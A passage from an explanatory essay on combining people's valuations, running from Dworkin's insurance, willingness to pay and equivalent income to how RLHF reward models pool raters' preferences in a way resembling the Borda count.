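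Trials of quadratic voting have been smaller. In 2019 Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives gave each of their members 100 tokens to vote on which bills should get funding first, and a bill on equal pay came top. The legislators were setting priorities among themselves, and equal influence is a sensible aim for that, whatever it implies about total welfare. The economists Alessandra Casella and Luis Sanchez tested the method on Californians with four initiatives prepared for the 2016 ballot. Minorities with strong preferences won some votes they would have lost under majority rule, and estimated welfare rose.

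### Expensive needs and Dworkin's insurance

The auction has a more serious problem when people differ in their needs. Suppose Rosa and Edward each have 100 clamshells on Dworkin's island, and Rosa has to spend 60 of hers on insulin. She could have bought Edward's bundle instead, but she would die without insulin. Nobody envies anybody else's bundle, so the auction passes the test, even though Rosa has only 40 clamshells left for food and shelter. She also has less influence than Edward on the price of everything else.

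Dworkin replied that health and talent are resources too, so a division isn't equal if it ignores them. But the auctioneer can't transfer Edward's pancreas to Rosa, so somebody has to decide how much to compensate her. Dworkin proposed to settle this with an imaginary insurance market. The castaways have equal wealth and know how common each misfortune is, but not who will suffer it. Each decides how much cover to buy. The government then sets taxes and benefits to copy the result.

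Insurance that pays 60 clamshells costs 6 per person if one castaway in ten needs insulin. If everyone would buy it, the government can tax everyone 6 clamshells and pay Rosa 60, which leaves her and Edward with 94 each for other things. If the treatment cost 900 clamshells instead, the premium would be 90. Few people would give up nine tenths of their wealth for it, so Dworkin would not require the government to provide it. According to the Crooked Timber blog post *Dworkin, death-panels, drug research etc*, Dworkin thought almost nobody would buy insurance for life support in a persistent vegetative state.

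Andrew Williams, who defends the proposal, considers this limit an advantage. A rule that always puts the worst-off person first could require enormous sacrifices for tiny benefits, and a milder rule leaves officials to judge how much priority the worst off should get. With insurance, that priority depends on what people themselves would give up to be protected.

Hypothetical insurance does not always give the result that Dworkin would want. Suppose a castaway's well-being is *b*√*a*, where *a* is her clamshells and *b* is 2 if she can see and 1 if she is blind, and there is an even chance of either. With 100 clamshells in both cases, one more would add twice as much to her well-being if she could see. To maximise her expected well-being, she would choose a policy that left her with 160 clamshells if sighted and 40 if blind, so the insurance would make blind people poorer. The economist John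 Roemer raised this kind of problem in 1985. Needing insulin is different because paying for it leaves a person with fewer clamshells, which makes each remaining one more valuable to her. Hypothetical insurance therefore compensates people reliably when a disability raises their costs, but may not when it reduces how much they benefit from money.

A utilitarian planner would do the same, because giving 160 clamshells to each sighted person and 40 to each blind person maximises total well-being in the example. Someone who finds this division unfair should doubt the plain sum of well-being as well as the insurance.

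Michael Otsuka argues that insurance falls short even when it pays out to the right people. Someone who goes blind and receives partial compensation may still prefer a sighted person's health and wealth to her own. Insurance therefore leaves some people envying others' health and wealth taken together, even when nobody envies anyone else's bundle. Removing that envy too would require enormous transfers to people whom money can hardly help, and Otsuka accepts that this would lead to "mutually shared misery". He is willing to balance equality against other values to avoid this, whereas Dworkin regarded equality as the sovereign political virtue. Dworkin answered that people are equal if they face the same risks on the same terms, even if some are unlucky later.

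To test this answer, Otsuka imagines that the castaways all have the same chance of developing a horrible mental illness and can buy only very expensive insurance for a treatment that barely works. Then someone discovers a miracle cure, and cheap insurance covers it. On Dworkin's view, the castaways were already equal before the discovery. Otsuka thinks the cure obviously brings them closer to equality. Williams replies that Otsuka and Dworkin are talking about different things. Dworkin's theory is about how a society should respond to the facts it faces, and before the discovery the society could do nothing more for the victims. One can still regret the earlier situation as less just without accusing anyone of treating the victims unfairly.

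Otsuka's other argument is about the clamshells. Dworkin's insurance would justify a steep tax on inheritances, but some people would still inherit more than others. If that is acceptable because everyone could have insured against a small inheritance, it should also be acceptable to hand out unequal numbers of clamshells at random, provided that the castaways could insure against getting few. Yet Dworkin had said that an auction with unequal money would have no appeal. Whatever justice requires, only the budgets people have when they bid matter for adding up their valuations. If Bob had a fair chance of getting 300 clamshells but drew 50, his bids will be low because he has so few, and a sum that treats those bids as a measure of what he wants will give his wants too little weight.

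## Why does access to alternatives matter?

Two people with equal budgets and the same wants can put very different values on the same thing if only one of them has a good alternative. Suppose Maya and Noor live in different villages on the same bank of a river. They earn the same wage wherever they work, but each would pay up to $30 a day to get to a job she prefers on the far bank. Maya's village has a ferry, which costs her $8 a day in fares and time. Noor's village has no ferry, so she works near home. A new bridge would let either of them cross for $2.

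The most someone will pay for an option is its value to her minus the value of her best alternative. For Maya this is (30 − 2) − (30 − 8) = $6 a day, and for Noor it is (30 − 2) − 0 = $28. They care equally about getting across, so the amounts differ only because Maya can take the ferry and Noor can't.

### When the gap is the right number to add

If the ferry keeps running on the same terms, $6 and $28 are the right figures for deciding whether to build the bridge. Counting $28 for Maya would credit the bridge with $22 of benefit that she already gets from the ferry. The two figures can be added when the project is small, everything else stays fixed, and a dollar is worth the same to both women.

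Adding valuations goes wrong when the alternatives change too. Suppose 500 commuters are in Maya's position and 100 are in Noor's, so the bridge is worth 500 × 6 + 100 × 28 = $5,800 a day. If the ferry closes before the survey, all 600 commuters will offer $28 and the total rises to $16,800, although the bridge is no more useful than before. The extra $11,000 is what the ferry's passengers lost when it closed. An analyst who subtracts that loss gets $5,800 again, but one who starts after the closure gets $16,800. A company that owned the ferry and wanted to build a toll bridge could therefore nearly triple the bridge's measured benefits by closing the ferry first.

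The fallback also matters when economists use valuations to compare how well off people are. Bhattacharya (2023), in *Incorporating Social Welfare in Program-Evaluation and Treatment Choice*, measures a person's welfare as the income that would leave her equally well off if she had to take the "outside option", which is none of the options under study. The measured welfare of anyone who takes the outside option is therefore just her income, however good or bad that option is.

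If the bridge is the only option under study, the ferry is part of Maya's outside option. Once the bridge opens, Maya's measured welfare is her income plus $6 and Noor's is her income plus $28, even though they have the same income and cross the same bridge to the same kind of job. If the analyst also lists the ferry as an option, measured welfare is income plus $28 for both. So the measure can compare people fairly only if what remains in the outside option is equally good for all of them.

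### What a dollar buys

Access also changes how much a dollar adds to well-being. In the earlier example, well-being is *a* × *b* and a dollar adds *b* units. Suppose *b* measures the shops, transport and services within reach, and is 4 for Maya and 1 for Noor, who have $10 each. For a project that adds 4 units to her own well-being, Maya would pay $1 and Noor would pay $4. Noor would pay more because she has little else to spend her money on. Her poor access inflates her valuation, whereas a low income would reduce it.

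The bias can also go the other way. Suppose Maya and Noor each have $10, and well-being is the logarithm of money plus free services. Maya's village has free services that would otherwise cost her $10, and Noor's has none. A dollar adds about 1/20 of a unit to Maya's well-being and 1/10 to Noor's, so Noor would pay about half as much as Maya for the same small gain. Money does little for a worker in a remote camp with nothing to buy, but a lot for a patient who has to pay for her own surgery. An analyst who knows only that access is unequal therefore can't tell which group's valuations are too high.

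People who face different prices also trade goods off at different rates. If everyone can buy vegetables at $1 a kilo, converting a sum from dollars to kilos of vegetables can't change its sign. But suppose vegetables cost $1 a kilo in Maya's village and $4 in Noor's, and a policy benefits Maya by $6 and costs Noor $8. The sum in dollars is −$2. In vegetables, Maya gains 6 kilos and Noor loses 2, so the sum is +4 kilos. This reversal can happen even if their incomes are equal, because they can't exchange money for vegetables at the same rate.

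Distance can have the same effect as a higher price. Fleurbaey (2008), in *Willingness-to-pay and the equivalence approach*, gives the example of people who live far from an opera house and must also pay for transport and a hotel to spend an evening there. Rations also make people's trade-offs differ. Someone who gets ten hours of home care a week and wants more may be willing to pay $60 for another hour even if the official price is $20. Hammond uses this higher figure, called a shadow price, to value a change in the ration. A town that used $20 for everyone would understate the benefit of extra care to the people who are most short of it.

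### Paying to get something and being paid to go without it

A survey can ask what people would pay to get something, or what they would accept to go without it. Hanemann (1991), in *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, showed that the gap between the two answers can be very large when the thing has few substitutes. Many economists had expected the answers to be nearly equal, apart from small effects of income.

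Suppose someone has $100, and a project would raise the quality of her local health care, *b*, from 0.5 to 1. The table shows what she would pay for the project and what she would accept to forgo it, under three assumptions about how well money can replace health care.

| Well-being | Can money replace health care? | Would pay | Would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + 100*b* | Perfectly | $50 | $50 |
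| *a* × *b* | Partly | $50 | $100 |
| The smaller of *a* and 100*b* | Not at all | $50 | No amount is enough |

In the second row, for example, she starts with a well-being of 100 × 0.5 = 50. With the project, she could pay $50 and still have 50 × 1 = 50. Without it, she would need $200 to reach the 100 units the project would have given her.

All three people offer $50, so a survey of willingness to pay shows no difference between them. Nobody can pay more than she has, but the compensation she would need for a loss has no upper limit. Hammond points out that some losses are so drastic that no finite payment makes up for them, so they have no money measure. The wording of the question therefore matters most for the people with the fewest alternatives. If the council considers closing the only clinic in the poor district, it will get a much smaller figure by asking what residents would pay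 to keep it than by asking what they would accept to lose it.

In experiments, people ask on average about seven times as much to give something up as others offer to get it. *Resolving Differences in Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Shogren, Shin and Kliebenstein, 1994) tested whether substitutes explain the gap. Asking and offered prices converged for chocolate bars and coffee mugs, which have close substitutes, but stayed apart for a reduced health risk, even when participants took part in the market many times. *Experiments on the Difference between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (1993) found that a substitute narrowed the gap without closing it. Access to substitutes therefore seems to be only part of the explanation, and another part is the endowment effect, in which people value a thing more once they own it.

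### Projects that pass separately and fail together

Governments usually value each project as if it were the only change being made. Suppose each household in the poor district would pay $40 for a clinic, or $35 for a free bus to a good hospital. A household that has one needs the other less, so it would pay only $50 for both. If each project costs $30 per household, each passes a cost-benefit test on its own. Together they cost $60 and are worth $50, so the package fails.

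A presidential order of 1981 required the benefits of major US regulations to outweigh their costs. Separate research teams often valued the parts of a regulation independently, and agencies then added up the results. In *A Theory of Benefit Cost Analysis for Complex Regulatory Programs*, Hoehn and Randall (1985) found that this procedure is generally invalid and most often overstates the benefits. They returned to the problem in *Too Many Proposals Pass the Benefit Cost Test*, first published in 1989. In a study of freight regulation that they cite, the usual method misstated the net effect on welfare by 300 to 400%.

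They describe two valid methods. An analyst can ask about the whole package at once, or can value each part on the assumption that the earlier parts are already in place. In the example, if the clinic is valued first, it is worth $40 and the bus adds $10. If the bus is valued first, it is worth $35 and the clinic adds $15. Both orders give the correct total of $50, but the value assigned to each project depends on the order.

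Projects can also complement each other. A clinic across the river and a bridge to it may each be worth little without the other. Each could then fail its own test even though the two together would pass. In either case, people's valuations are accurate for one project considered alone, but adding them assumes that each household's alternatives stay the same while the government is changing them.

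### Putting everyone on a scale from 0 to 1

One way to avoid using money is to score each person's worst option 0 and best option 1, place the other options in between, and add up the scores. Economists call this rule relative utilitarianism. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, derive it from Harsanyi's premises and one more.

They measure the strength of a preference by probability. Rosa's utility for the park is 0.6 of the way from the racetrack to the clinic, so moving from the racetrack to the park is as good for her as a 60-percentage-point increase in her chance of getting the clinic rather than the racetrack. Their extra premise is that society should be indifferent when only two people care about a choice, they want opposite things, and their preferences are equally strong by this measure. It follows that the weights in Harsanyi's sum must be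 equal when everyone's utility runs from 0 to 1.

Karni and Weymark present this as an ethical judgement. As Robbins proposed in 1938, it treats people as if they had the same capacity for well-being, even if they don't. They acknowledge that their arguments for measuring strength this way are contentious, and they don't claim to have made a compelling case for using the rule.

One drawback is that an extra option can reverse the ranking of two others. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cat each use a private scale to score three uses for a vacant plot: a workshop (*x*), a playground (*y*) and a swimming pool (*z*).

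| | Original scores for *x*, *y*, *z* | Scaled with *z*: *x* | Scaled with *z*: *y* | Scaled without *z*: *x* | Scaled without *z*: *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0, 10, 100 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bob | 20, 0, 40 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cat | 0, 4, 20 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 | 2 |

Everyone likes the pool best, so it wins if the town can afford it. If it can't, the town has to choose between the workshop and the playground. The workshop wins by 0.5 to 0.3 if the pool was on the form, but the playground wins by 2 to 1 if it wasn't, even though nobody's opinion of either has changed. The result changes because including the pool shrinks Ann's preference between the workshop and the playground to a tenth of her scale, but Bob's only to half of his.

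A fixed list of every conceivable option would prevent these reversals, but the ends of the scale would then be outcomes like immense wealth and an agonising death. If someone had an unusual horror of death, the differences between options like workshops and playgrounds would take up very little of her scale.

If we scale each person's valuations over only the options she can get, the problem with Rosa's and Edward's 0 to 10 scales returns, and unequal access makes it worse. If Noor can choose only between two dull jobs, one gets the lowest score on her scale and the other gets the highest, even though the difference between them is small.

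### The price of avoiding a shock

People's own valuations can similarly shift with the options. In *The Price of Pain and the Value of Suffering*, Vlaev, Seymour and colleagues (2009) gave volunteers money that they could keep or spend to avoid electric shocks. After feeling a shock, volunteers bid for relief from more of the same kind. The researchers paired medium shocks with either low or high ones.

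Volunteers offered more to avoid the medium shock when the other shock was low than when it was high. They also offered more when the researchers gave them more money. The medium shock was equally strong each time, so an analyst who added up the bids would have given the same pain more weight among people who had felt only milder shocks. Outside the laboratory, an analyst could similarly undervalue treatment for moderate pain in patients who are used to severe pain.

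In *Magnitude-sensitive preference formation*, Srivastava, Vul and Schrater argue from these results that people have no fixed internal measure of value. That seems too strong, because a person could have a fairly stable sense of how bad a shock is and still adjust her bid to the situation. *Pain Relativity in Motor Control* (2010), a later experiment, concludes more cautiously that the representations of pain that guide action are at least partly relative.

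Other researchers recommend putting a price on pain. According to AlphaGalileo's *How much does it hurt?*, a study involving the economist Carlos Alós-Ferrer found that prices detected the effects of pain relief more consistently than the usual ratings from one to ten, and allowed more meaningful comparisons between people. Both findings can be right, because prices may be better than ratings when everyone in a study has the same money and faces the same pains, but misleading when they don't.

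### Preferences that adapt to narrow options

Noor still wants to cross the river even though she has no ferry, but people may stop wanting what they can't have. The philosopher Jon Elster named his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If we go by the fox's opinion, keeping him away from the grapes does him no harm. Elster saw this as a problem for utilitarians who measure welfare by how far people get what they want. If Noor had grown up believing that jobs across the river weren't for people like her, she might offer $3 for the bridge instead of $28.

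Amartya Sen made a similar argument about poverty. People who have been deprived for a long time may lower their hopes and report that they are content. He cites a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, in which widows complained of poor health much less often than widowers, although widows were generally more deprived. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in a village in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and did not protest until a government programme told them about conditions elsewhere.

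An analyst could try to correct for this by using the valuations people would have with better options. The usual objection is that this is paternalistic. Noor may offer $3 because she has given up hope or because she likes working near her parents, and the analyst can't tell which from the number. Replacing her $3 with $28 would substitute the analyst's judgement for hers. Options also shape everyone's preferences to some extent, including those of rich people who are used to luxuries, so an analyst who discounted every adapted preference would have few left to count.

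Nussbaum answers that governments should secure certain basic capabilities for everyone and leave people free to decide whether to use them. For Noor, this means giving her a way across the river without making her take a job on the other side. The town could run a trial ferry from her village for a year and then repeat the survey. If she still offered $3, the council would have much better grounds for accepting her figure. The trial would respect her judgement more than overriding it would, but the town would have to decide to pay for the ferry before her own valuation could justify it.

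Asking people how satisfied they are doesn't avoid the problem. Fleurbaey imagines two people who have the same preferences and agree that one of them has the better life. That person may still be less satisfied, because he used to have even more, while the other is pleased that things are improving. Ranking their lives by satisfaction would then contradict their shared judgment about whose life is better.

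### Comparing people at the same level of access

Fleurbaey defends a different measure, called equivalent income. It starts with a reference level for everything that matters besides income, such as prices, health and public services. A person's equivalent income is the income that would make her exactly as well off at the reference level as she is now. If she has income *m* and circumstances *z*, and the reference is *z*₀, her equivalent income *M* solves

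*u*(*M*, *z*₀) = *u*(*m*, *z*)

This is the same as her income minus what she would pay to move from her own circumstances to the reference.

Suppose Maya and Noor each have $100 a day, and the reference includes a bridge. Before the bridge opens, Maya's equivalent income is $100 − $6 = $94 and Noor's is $100 − $28 = $72. When it opens, both rise to $100. Noor's $28 still measures the bridge's benefit to her, but it now also shows how much worse off she was than Maya, so a social welfare function can give her priority.

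Equivalent income requires only each person's ranking of incomes and circumstances. It doesn't compare people's feelings, and critics consider this omission a defect. Two people with the same ranking, income and circumstances get the same equivalent income even if one is ecstatic and the other is miserable.

The measure can also rank someone lower even though she has more of everything. Suppose the reference includes an opera house nearby. Lena has $105 a day, lives half an hour from the opera and would pay $30 a day to live next to it. Omar has $100 a day, lives an hour away and doesn't care about opera. So Lena's equivalent income is $75 and Omar's is $100.

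Fleurbaey replies that any method that respects people's preferences will sometimes do this. Suppose situation A is better than B in every respect, and C is better than D in every respect. Lena is indifferent between A and D, and Omar is indifferent between B and C. If the person with more of everything were always better off, Lena in A would be better off than Omar in B, and Omar in C would be better off than Lena in D. But respecting their preferences means treating Lena as equally well off in A and D, and Omar as equally well off in B and C, so each would have to be better off than the other. Fleurbaey would rather give up the rule that having more of everything makes a person better off than overrule people's preferences about their own lives.

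Adding up equivalent incomes can also favour inequality. In an example adapted from the economists Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson, two people have the same preferences and start with one unit each of two goods. Well-being is the smaller of the amount of the first good and one plus the amount of the second, and both goods have a reference price of $1. Each person's equivalent income is $1, because one unit of the first good alone would give them the same well-being. If we move a tenth of a unit of the first good from one person to the other, their equivalent incomes become $0.90 and $1.20. The sum rises from $2 to $2.10, although the transfer has only made two identical people unequal. Fleurbaey reports that social rankings based on equivalent incomes can rule out such results only by giving absolute priority to the worse-off person, which a sum does not do.

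The most persistent objection is that somebody has to choose the reference, and the choice can decide who counts as worse off. Suppose Lena and Omar both move next to the opera, and she has $100 a day while he has $110. If the reference is having an opera nearby, their equivalent incomes are $100 and $110, so Lena counts as worse off. If the reference is having no opera nearby, Lena would need an extra $30 to make up for losing it and Omar would need nothing, so their equivalent incomes are $130 and $110, and Omar counts as worse off. In general, a higher reference level gives more priority to people who lack the thing and care a lot about it.

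Fleurbaey suggests choosing a reference level at which it seems reasonable to compare people by income alone, whatever their preferences. For health, he thinks this is clearly good health, because nobody suggests adjusting healthy people's incomes for how much they enjoy being healthy. By the same reasoning, if Lena and Omar both live next to the opera, we should compare their actual incomes. Principles of fairness can sometimes determine the reference too. In one model of work and taxation, it follows from the principle that the government should leave incomes alone when everyone is equally productive.

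Choosing a reference is harder for prices. Fleurbaey suggests one close to what people actually pay, but if meat is a cheaper source of protein than vegetables, he would consider one at which the two diets cost the same. Committed vegetarians would then count as worse off than meat-eaters on the same income. He also finds it difficult to say what a normal level of public goods or social connections would be. Choosing one involves a judgement about what everyone should have access to, which can't be derived from Lena's or Omar's preferences.

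## What is added up when an AI model is trained on raters' preferences?

AI developers also combine many people's valuations, but collect them as choices between pieces of text instead of as payments. A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of human writing. It tends to reproduce the patterns in that writing, including harmful ones, so developers train it further on people's judgements of its outputs. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the dominant method for doing this.

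### From a prompt to a trained model

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that helps American students apply to college and learns from its customers' feedback. Suppose a student asks how to prepare, and the model writes two answers. Answer A covers only essays and campus visits. Answer B gives some of that space to the Pell Grant, which is financial aid for low-income students. The company asks a rater to pick the more helpful answer. It collects many such choices, across many prompts and raters, and pools them anonymously.

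The company then fits a reward model, a learned function that gives each output a single score *r*. The usual basis for this is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a rater chooses A over B depends only on the difference between their scores, *d* = *r*(A) − *r*(B):

*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

The chance is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A's score is higher by 1, and 98% if it is higher by 4.

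To fit the reward model, the company looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. This means minimising the loss

*L* = Σ log(1 + e^(−(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected))))

where the sum runs over all the comparisons. A comparison adds little to the loss if the chosen output has a much higher score than the rejected one, and a lot if it has a much lower score. Suppose A and B are the only outputs and raters choose A in a share *s* of the comparisons. The loss is then lowest when the formula predicts exactly that share, so *d* = log(*s*/(1 − *s*)).

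Finally, the company trains the language model to produce high-scoring outputs, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. A popular alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model on the raters' choices without a separate reward model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that DPO combines people's preferences in the same way and includes no theory of whose preferences should count.

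Developers vary this procedure in ways that affect what the scores mean. Some ask several raters about each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Some use constitutional AI, in which a model judges outputs by a list of written principles and its judgements replace some of the human ones. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that writing the principles is also a way of combining people's views, and that someone still has to decide what happens when two principles conflict. According to Coyne, developers differ strikingly in how they choose raters, word the instructions, check the answers and combine them, and their technical reports often give only part of the reasoning or none. The reports may therefore not explain why one rater's judgement counted as much as another's.

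### Pooling raters who disagree

If all raters shared the same view of A and B and their answers differed only because of occasional mistakes, the scores would measure that shared view. Suppose instead that 85% of raters prefer A by 0.5 and 15% prefer B by 4, on a utility scale that allows comparison between raters. In the college example, the 15% are students who need the grant. Each rater chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with her own utilities in place of the scores.

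Raters in the majority then choose A 62.2% of the time, and raters in the minority choose it 1.8% of the time. In the pooled data, the share of choices that go to A is

0.85 × 62.2% + 0.15 × 1.8% = 53.2%

so A's score is higher by log(0.532/0.468), or about 0.13. Yet average utility is higher for B, by

0.15 × 4 − 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.175

The reward model scores the wrong answer higher because choice probabilities don't grow in proportion to the strength of a preference. A preference of 0.5 moves a rater's chance of choosing A 12.2 percentage points away from 50%. A preference of 4 is eight times as strong but moves it only 48.2 points, about four times as far, because nobody can choose an answer more than 100% of the time. The majority therefore raises the pooled share choosing A by 0.85 × 12.2 = 10.4 points, while the minority lowers it by only 0.15 × 48.2 = 7.2.

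The next table keeps the majority's preference at 0.5 and changes the strength of the minority's.

| Minority prefers B by | Share of choices for A | A's lead in reward | A's lead in average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58.6% | +0.346 | +0.350 |
| 2 | 54.7% | +0.188 | +0.125 |
| 4 | 53.2% | +0.127 | −0.175 |
| 20 | 52.9% | +0.116 | −2.575 |

When everyone's preferences are mild, the reward is almost the same as average utility, because the formula is close to a straight line near 50%. But the reward hardly changes as the minority's stake grows. Even if the grant decided whether these students could go to college, the majority's choices alone would give A a 52.9% share, and A would still get the higher score.

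Further training can turn this small lead into a large one. Halpern and colleagues show that, ideally, it multiplies the original chance of each output by e^(*βr*), then rescales the chances to add up to one. The number *β* sets how strongly training favours outputs with a high reward *r*. If A and B start out equally likely, the trained model writes A 53% of the time when *β* is 1, but 98% when *β* is 30.

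Collecting more choices of the same kind wouldn't help. If every rater preferred A by about 0.13, 53.2% of choices would go to A, as before, but A would have the higher average utility. No analysis of the pooled choices could distinguish these two populations. Halpern and colleagues explain that this problem arises unless the chance of choosing an output rises in a straight line with the strength of the preference. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a similar result for raters who always choose the output they prefer. The town council had the same problem when it tried to compare Rosa's utilities with Edward's, although it knew which of them had made each choice.

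### The Borda count

When there are more than two outputs, pooled training resembles a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores an option by how often voters prefer it to the other options. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under ideal conditions, a reward model ranks outputs in the same order as their Borda counts. Their proof covers what they call hidden context, which is anything that influences a rater's choice but is not available to the reward model, including who the rater is, what instructions she had, and random noise in her judgement.

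The reason lies in the loss. At the scores that minimise it, slightly raising or lowering the score of any one output *y* makes no difference. Working this out gives

average of 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)))) = average share of raters who choose *y* over *z*

where both averages run over all the outputs *z*. The right-hand side is the Borda count of *y*. The left-hand side depends on *y* only through its score and rises with it, so an output with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

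Suppose raters compare three answers and always choose the one they prefer. The last two rows of the table follow from the utilities in the first two.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 60% of raters | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility for 40% of raters | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average utility | 6 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Average share of choices won | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| Fitted score | 1.24 | 1.55 | 0 |

Answer A has by far the highest average utility, and 60% of raters prefer it to each of the others. But the reward model scores B highest, because everyone prefers B to C while 40% of raters put A last. Its fitted scores predict that only 42% of raters would choose A over B, when 60% actually do. A reward model can therefore rank the wrong answer first even when most raters prefer the answer with higher average utility in every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases exist. *Open Problems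 in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes them as a known defect of the Borda count that RLHF inherits.

Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours answers that nearly everyone finds acceptable over answers that divide people, which some people may see as a merit. The classic criticism is that it can favour bland answers over distinctive ones.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also derive a formula that clarifies what the Borda count adds up. If each rater ranks all the outputs, an output's Borda count is its average percentile in those rankings. In the table, the 60% gain nine times as much when they move from B to A as when they move from C to B, but the Borda count counts each move as one step. It reflects the strength of a preference between two outputs only through the number of other outputs ranked between them, which depends on which outputs the developer compares.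 As with scoring everyone's options from 0 to 1, each rater's favourite gets the same number however much she has at stake.

The reward model still ranks outputs by average utility if raters' departures from the average are random, unrelated from one output to the next, and spread in the same way for every output. In that case, raters whose preference for A over B is stronger than average are as common as raters whose preference is weaker. The 85/15 example is far from this balance, because 85% of raters prefer A and the rest prefer B much more strongly. Pooled choices are therefore a better guide to average utility when people differ in taste than when one group has far more at stake than the others.

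### How well the result describes real training

The proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues assumes unlimited data, pairs of outputs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any output any score. It also adds a small penalty for extreme scores, so that a best fit always exists. Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* warns that real data often don't meet these conditions. Developers may collect more comparisons of long or controversial outputs, and different groups of raters may judge different pairs.

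A real reward model must also score outputs that no rater has seen, so changing it to fit one comparison changes its scores for other outputs too. Halpern and colleagues describe a result showing that a reward model that adds up weighted features of an output can score B higher than A even though every rater prefers A. The Borda count never does this, so the failure comes from the restricted model and not from the voting rule.

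The rule also depends on other details of the data. If developers first replace each set of ratings with the majority's choice, the reward model ranks outputs by how many of the others they beat by majority, and A would win in the table. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF follows the majority on each pair when only one rater judges each comparison. The Borda count is therefore a useful approximation to what pooling does, but not always the actual rule.

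The equation behind the proof is older than language models. Halpern and colleagues trace it to Ernst Zermelo, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry later rediscovered it independently. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed what it implies when raters disagree, and other researchers have since treated the voting rule as something developers can choose. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) shows that different loss functions correspond to voting rules with different properties. A developer who uses the standard loss has made an ethical choice, whether or not anyone intended it, just as an analyst who adds up raw dollars has.

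### What a rating is a valuation of

The 85/15 example assumes that each rater reports what an answer would do for her. But raters often judge answers by a different question, and datasets sometimes combine judgments on several questions. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied this with a public dataset in which raters judged half of the comparisons by which answer was more helpful and honest, and the other half by which was less harmful. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on both, then tested all three on pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

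| Training data | Gave the harmful answer a higher score | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model predicted helpfulness almost as well as the model trained only on helpfulness, but it gave the harmful answer the higher score in a quarter of the jailbreak pairs. Its score was a compromise between two standards, and neither group of raters had said how to weigh one against the other.

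A rater's answer to a single question can express different kinds of preference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) uses "welfare preferences" for what people want for themselves, leaving aside everyone else's welfare. All-things-considered preferences also include moral and social reasons. Elicited preferences are whatever people report when a developer asks, and they may reflect either of the other two or something else. Harsanyi's theorem applies most naturally to welfare preferences, but RLHF uses elicited ones.

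In one of their examples, a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Counting these answers equally makes sense if the developer wants to know how much users would enjoy the model in the short run. But if the question is whether the model should write such stories, the answers leave out the law and the claims of the stories' original writers. A developer who relied on them would be treating accurate answers about enjoyment as answers about what is right.

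Surveys that ask people what they would pay to protect the environment have had a similar problem for decades. Nyborg (1996), in *The Political Man and Contingent Valuation*, suggests that some respondents report what the environment is worth to them, while others consider what would be best for society. The published version, *Homo Economicus and Homo Politicus* (2000), describes these as the roles of consumer and citizen. Both kinds of answer may be sincere and careful, but their sum measures neither what the environment is worth to respondents personally nor what they think is best for society.

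Suppose cleaner air would be worth $10 to Rosa and $4 to Edward, a dollar is worth the same to both, and both think everyone's well-being counts equally. Rosa answers as a consumer and says $10. Edward answers as a citizen and imagines that he alone can pay for the improvement, so he includes Rosa's gain and says $14. Adding their answers gives $24, although together they gain only $14. This counts Rosa's gain twice, which neither of them would think fair.

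The difference can be very large in a large population. Nyborg calculates that if cleaner air were worth a tenth of a cent to each of Norway's 4.3 million people, a citizen who imagined paying alone would start from $4,300. If she imagined everybody paying the same amount, she might give roughly the answer she would give as a consumer. The total would depend on what respondents assumed about other people's payments, which surveys often don't specify.

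Nyborg offers this as a hypothesis and supports it with other researchers' surveys. In one, David Schkade and John Payne asked Americans what their households would pay to stop waterfowl dying in waste-oil ponds. The average answer was $99, but the 41% of respondents who mentioned that nobody would have to give much if everyone did their part averaged $33. One person on a tight budget offered $1,000. Answers like these are hard to explain as personal gains from having more waterfowl, although they could also reflect confusion or a wish to seem generous.

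The context of a question can affect which role people take. In an experiment by Icek Ajzen and colleagues, people offered more for a public good of little use to them if they had first unscrambled sentences about helping others. Coyne makes a similar point about instructions to raters. Asking which output best fits company policy encourages them to think like the developer. Asking whether most people would find an output offensive encourages them to predict others' views, and asking whether a system should be able to produce it encourages them to decide for everyone.

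In RLHF, the outcome can depend on whether raters choose for themselves or as citizens, on everyone's behalf. Suppose every rater in the 85/15 example knows all the utilities and chooses as a citizen, according to average utility. Each then prefers B by 0.175, and the reward model scores B higher by that amount. If only some raters in each group do this and the rest choose for themselves, A wins unless more than about 42% choose as citizens. The developer could therefore get either answer by changing how raters understand the question, even though the effects on students stay the same.

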